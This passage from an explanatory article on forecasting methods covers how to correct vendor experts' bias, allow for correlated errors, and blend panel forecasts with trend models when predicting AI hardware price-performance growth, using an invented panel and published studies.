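Here the forecast and outcome are growth factors, such as 1.40. The group offset is the affiliation bias, the average error that vendor experts share. The personal offset is how far one expert's average error differs from the group's, and noise is the error that varies from question to question. The model doesn't separate lies from honest mistakes, but this doesn't affect the correction as long as the mixture of the two stays the same.

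Suppose nine earlier questions about growth have resolved, and the vendors' average forecast was 0.06 too high. That is roughly the error of someone who forecasts 40% when the outcome is 32%. The vendors' error also varied between questions, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the standard error of the average is 0.12/√9, or 0.04. A true bias of zero would produce a result this large fairly often, so subtracting the whole 0.06 would treat luck as bias. The usual remedy is to shrink the estimate towards zero:

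correction = average past error × s² / (s² + SE²)

SE is the standard error, and s is the spread of biases the forecaster would have expected before seeing the record. If s is 0.04, the forecaster thought a bias between −0.04 and +0.04 was about two-thirds likely. SE and s are then equal, so the formula halves the correction to 0.03 and lowers the vendors' forecast from 40% to 36%. With four times as many independent questions, the standard error would be 0.02 and the correction 0.048. Nobody has measured s for hardware experts, so the forecaster has to choose it by judgement. Centring the expected biases on zero is also a judgement, but a reasonable one given how often vendors' forecasts have been too low.

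Personal offsets need even more shrinking. Suppose one vendor expert answered four of the nine questions and averaged 0.08 above colleagues, with a standard error of 0.057. If personal offsets also have a typical spread of 0.04, the formula keeps only a third of the difference. The rest of the example leaves personal offsets out.

### The gap between groups is not the bias

If a forecaster has no resolved questions and corrects the vendors' forecasts by subtracting the whole gap between the groups, the vendors' forecasts add nothing. The gap here is 0.09, and subtracting it lowers the vendors' forecasts to 28%, which is the academics' answer.

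The gap between the vendors' and academics' forecasts equals the vendors' bias minus the academics' bias, plus noise, so removing the whole gap assumes that the academics are right. Every group in the 2015 wind survey was far too pessimistic, so closing the gap between groups would have left most of the error.

### Eight experts who count as two

The plain average also gives the vendors two-thirds of the weight because there are twice as many of them. That is probably too much, because their errors aren't independent. They go to the same trade conferences and see many of the same customers' orders, so when one vendor's forecast is too high, the others probably are too. This shared error is separate from the group offset, which is the same on every question. A surge of duplicate orders might make all eight vendors too optimistic this year, and a cancelled product might make them too pessimistic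 the next.

If the errors of n experts each have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. The average of k independent experts would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts the group is worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the eight vendors count as 1.8 experts. If the academics' correlation is 0.2, perhaps because they work on different technologies, the four of them count as 2.5. The value of k never exceeds 1/ρ, so no number of vendor staff would count as more than two independent experts. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

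The forecaster can estimate ρ from how closely experts' past errors moved together after subtracting the average error. With nine questions, the estimate will be very rough.

A more flexible method uses a statistical model to estimate how alike the members of each group are. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (Wilson, Farrow and colleagues, 2023) assumes that experts' medians scatter around a group average, and that the group averages scatter around an overall one. This stops a large group from dominating. If experts within each group agree closely and the groups differ, the model counts each group as roughly one expert. For the invented panel, that would give 34% before any correction for bias. Across 45 earlier expert studies, the method scored better than equal weighting and Cooke's performance weighting on a measure of how much probability each forecast placed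 near the true answer.

Wilson and colleagues suggest grouping experts by the reasons they give. That could suit hardware panels better than grouping by employer, because an academic who relies on Nvidia's product schedule will share the errors of Nvidia's staff. The model could also include a level for companies within the vendor group. *Combining Expert Opinions in Prior Elicitation* (Albert, Donnet and colleagues, 2012) uses three levels of variation for a question about how long PhD students take to submit their theses. But these models cannot show which group is right, because they compare experts with each other and not with outcomes.

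Questions can be correlated, just as experts can. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, examined three social-science studies in which many questions were about the same indicator in different regions or years. By the baseline estimates, the 18 to 21 seed questions in each study carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Those figures are for the calibration score, which depends only on the interval each outcome fell in. The equivalent number of independent questions can be lower for an average error, because sorting outcomes into intervals hides some of the dependence.

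Most of the questions in the invented record come from the same boom, so the vendors' errors on them may be correlated. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.25, the nine questions provide only as much information as three independent ones. The standard error then rises from 0.04 to 0.07, and the correction falls from 0.03 to 0.015.

### The whole calculation

If the nine questions really were independent, the forecaster subtracts 0.03 from the vendors' log growth of 0.336, leaving 0.306. The combined forecast is then

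(1.8 × 0.306 + 2.5 × 0.247) / (1.8 + 2.5) = 0.272

or 31% a year, and a thousandfold gain takes 25.4 years instead of 22.5. The table shows what happens when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to rise 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all twelve | 35.9% | 22.5 |
| Correct the vendors by 0.03, but count everyone equally | 33.2% | 24.1 |
| Allow for correlated errors, but make no correction | 32.9% | 24.3 |
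| **Do both** | **31.2%** | **25.4** |
| Do both, with the full correction of 0.06 | 29.6% | 26.7 |
| Do both, with questions that are correlated | 32.0% | 24.9 |
| Do both, with a vendor correlation of 0.2 | 32.4% | 24.6 |
| Do both, with a vendor correlation of 0.8 | 30.5% | 25.9 |
| Do both, but academics were 0.06 too low in the past | 33.5% | 23.9 |
| Do both, but vendors were 0.06 too low in the past | 34.5% | 23.3 |
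| Treat the whole gap as vendor bias | 28.0% | 28.0 |

Correcting the bias and allowing for correlation each lower the plain average by about three points. Assuming that the academics are right lowers it the most. Moving the correlation from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the result by only two points. The direction of the vendors' past errors matters more, as does the academics' record, which a forecaster worried about commercial interest may not think to check.

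The calculation assumes that the two groups' errors are unrelated. If the same boom has misled both vendors and academics, reweighting their forecasts won't remove the error they share.

### Does correcting for past bias work?

Using past errors to correct new forecasts often makes them worse. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, tested this on 18 quantities in the US Energy Information Administration's annual outlook, such as gas prices and electricity sales. They began with errors from 1985 to 2002 and corrected the outlooks published from 2003 to 2014. For most of the quantities, the published forecast was more accurate than the corrected one. Coal production and household energy use were the exceptions.

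Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, ran a similar test on surveys of professional economic forecasters. They estimated the average error from at least ten years of data, used it to correct the next forecast, and updated the estimate each quarter. The correction made forecasts three quarters ahead less accurate for 11 of 12 series on output, prices, jobs and spending. For one measure of inflation, it raised the total squared error by 42%.

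But the same correction improved forecasts of all eight interest rates and bond yields they tested, cutting squared error by 6% to 40%. A correction works when the bias lasts, and this one lasted because rates fell for decades and forecasters kept underestimating the fall. AMD's early forecasts of the AI chip market were similarly too low. Raising them would have worked during the boom, but the same correction would make forecasts worse in a slump.

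Biases change in other forecasts too. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, a post on US inflation forecasts from 1970 to 2021, finds that they do not. *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026) describes a study of the European Central Bank in which inflation forecasts were biased mainly when inflation exceeded 1.8%, a pattern hidden by the average over all periods. Chip vendors' forecasts might likewise need one offset for shortages and another for gluts, but there have been too few of either to estimate both offsets well.

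A forecaster can also let the record decide whether to correct at all. Capistrán and Timmermann (2008), in *Forecast Combination With Entry and Exit of Experts*, replaced the average forecast with

corrected forecast = α + β × average forecast

where α and β come from past forecasts and outcomes. They used the correction only if it fitted the past well enough to justify estimating two extra numbers. This reduced the typical error for close to half of 14 economic series. In simulations where the experts had no bias, always correcting raised the squared error by up to 5%, a small price if biases are common. But Capistrán and Timmermann started with 30 past forecasts of each series, far more than most hardware panels will have.

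None of these tests separates forecasters by commercial interest. A chip vendor's motives may last longer than whatever makes economists misjudge inflation, which would make its bias easier to correct. But if the vendor stops lobbying against export controls and starts seeking a subsidy, its bias could suddenly reverse.

### Widening the range instead

When the direction of the bias is unknown, the forecaster can keep the central estimate and widen the range. Kaack and colleagues centred a normal distribution on each published forecast and matched its spread to that of past errors. For all 18 quantities, these distributions described the outcomes better than the high and low scenarios in the outlook did.

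For the invented panel, allowing for correlated errors without correcting the vendors gives 33%. If one expert's error has a standard deviation of 0.16, the combined forecast has one of 0.16/√4.3, or 0.077, and the 80% range runs from 20% to 47% growth. An unknown bias adds to this as follows:

total spread = √(noise² + bias²)

A possible bias with a spread of 0.04 raises the total spread from 0.077 to 0.087 and widens the range to 19%–49%. Doubling the possible bias to 0.08 widens the range to 15%–53%. Because the spreads are squared before they are added, a modest bias of unknown direction makes little difference when the noise is already large.

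### Telling bias from noise

If vendors have a worse record than academics, the reason may be bias, but vendors may also know less or respond to more things that turn out to be irrelevant. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to separate these causes for yes-or-no questions.

They illustrate the difference between bias, information and noise with someone predicting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. Before either toss, the right answer is 25%. A forecaster who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, and the error is due to bias. One who has seen the first toss says 50% if it landed heads and 0% if it landed tails, so the variation reflects information. One who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first also says 50% or 0%, but that variation is noise.

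In the full model, an event happens if a hidden quantity Z* is above zero, and Z is the forecaster's reading of the evidence about it. With the variance of Z* set to one, the three parts are:

- bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*
- information = covariance of Z and Z*
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

For events that happen half the time, noise-free forecasters with a bias of 0.3 would give an average probability of 62%.

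The model compares two groups at once, so a forecaster could put vendors in one and academics in the other. Vendors might turn out to have more bias but also more information. Their forecasts would then be worth correcting, whereas noisy forecasts with little information should get less weight.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a US intelligence forecasting tournament. Training, teamwork and selecting talented forecasters improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise, even though the training was partly meant to reduce bias. Their later paper, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, finds that simple averaging also works almost entirely by reducing noise.

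Hardware panels will struggle to use the model, because it needs many resolved events. It also assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise. That is plausible when they are trying to score well, but not when they exaggerate on purpose.

### Blending with a trend

A trend forecast has no employer. In energy, simple models of this kind beat experts' cost forecasts, as Meng and colleagues found. The version that Farmer and Lafond tested in *How predictable is technological progress?* assumes that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a steady amount each year plus a random shock. The best guess is that the average past change will continue. The variance of the error after τ years is

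K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term grows because shocks accumulate. The second reflects the chance that the past average was a poor guide to the underlying trend.

Farmer and Lafond checked this with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each using only data from before its starting date. Errors grew with time about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. They adjusted the formula for this. The test makes the method look slightly better than it is, because they left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies those would be.

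Suppose a 15-year record shows price-performance growing 35% a year, or 0.30 in log growth. Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, and Farmer and Lafond's fitted line implies that at this rate the yearly shocks have a standard deviation (K) of about 0.25. Over the nine years from 2026 to 2035, their adjusted formula gives an 80% range of roughly 3-fold to 75-fold total improvement, or 13% to 62% a year. By comparison, the correction for vendor bias moved the central forecast by less than five percentage points. Nobody on the panel, vendor or academic, can foresee most of the shocks, so the experts' own ranges should probably be nearly as wide as the formula's.

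Weighting the trend and the corrected panel equally gives 33% a year. Equal weights are a reasonable default until there is a record of how accurate each has been. Adding a second trend method protects against error less than it seems to. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecasts based on time and forecasts based on accumulated production usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount.

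Exaggerated company figures can also bias a trend, but only if the exaggeration grows or shrinks over time. A maker that overstates the speed of every chip by 20% doesn't change the growth rate.

The other way to use history is to start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, but the choice of class can decide the answer. In Farmer and Lafond's data, cost declines imply that a dollar bought 65% more transistors each year, 57% more computer memory and 79% more hard-disk storage. A forecaster who chose these three would conclude that the vendors' 40% was too low. Most of the other technologies were chemicals, energy sources and household goods that improved by less than 15% a year, which would make even the academics look too optimistic. The hardware class is a closer match, but much of its progress came from an earlier period of chip-making. The forecaster should choose the class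 before seeing the experts' answers, because afterwards it would be easy to pick one that confirms a suspicion about them.

### How a correction can go too far

As with cuts to company leaders' forecasts, a correction helps only if it is less than twice the true bias. In the invented example, the record and the assumed spread put the vendors' bias at 0.03, give or take 0.028. Subtracting 0.03 has about a 30% chance of making that bias worse. The chance rises to about 50% if the full 0.06 is subtracted, and to about 70% for the whole gap of 0.09.

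Correcting too much also discards what the vendors know. Suppose that next year they see good results from a new packaging process and raise their forecast from 40% to 46%, while the academics, who haven't seen the results, stay at 28%. With a fixed offset of 0.03, the combined forecast still rises from 31% to between 33% and 34%. A forecaster who always removes the whole gap stays at 28% and treats the vendors' increase as extra bias.

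Experts may also respond to the correction. In Cain's experiments, some advisers seemed to exaggerate more when they expected listeners to discount their advice. Suppose vendor experts exaggerate by 0.06, and the forecaster subtracts half of the previous round's error. The first correction is 0.03. If the experts anticipate it and add 0.03, their next forecasts are 0.09 too high, so the following correction is 0.045. Eventually the forecasts settle at 0.12 too high and the correction at 0.06, which leaves a bias of 0.06, the same as with no correction. If the forecaster subtracts a larger share of the error as the record grows, the exaggeration settles at a higher level or keeps growing. The forecaster also subtracts 0.06 from the forecasts of any honest vendor expert, who has no bias to correct.

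The forecaster can make it harder for experts to cancel out the correction by exaggerating. One way is to withhold the size of the correction until they have answered. Another is to rely more on corrections based on each expert's own record as that record grows, so that experts who exaggerate are discounted more later and honest colleagues keep their influence. The prospect of a later discount does little to deter an expert who expects to answer only once.
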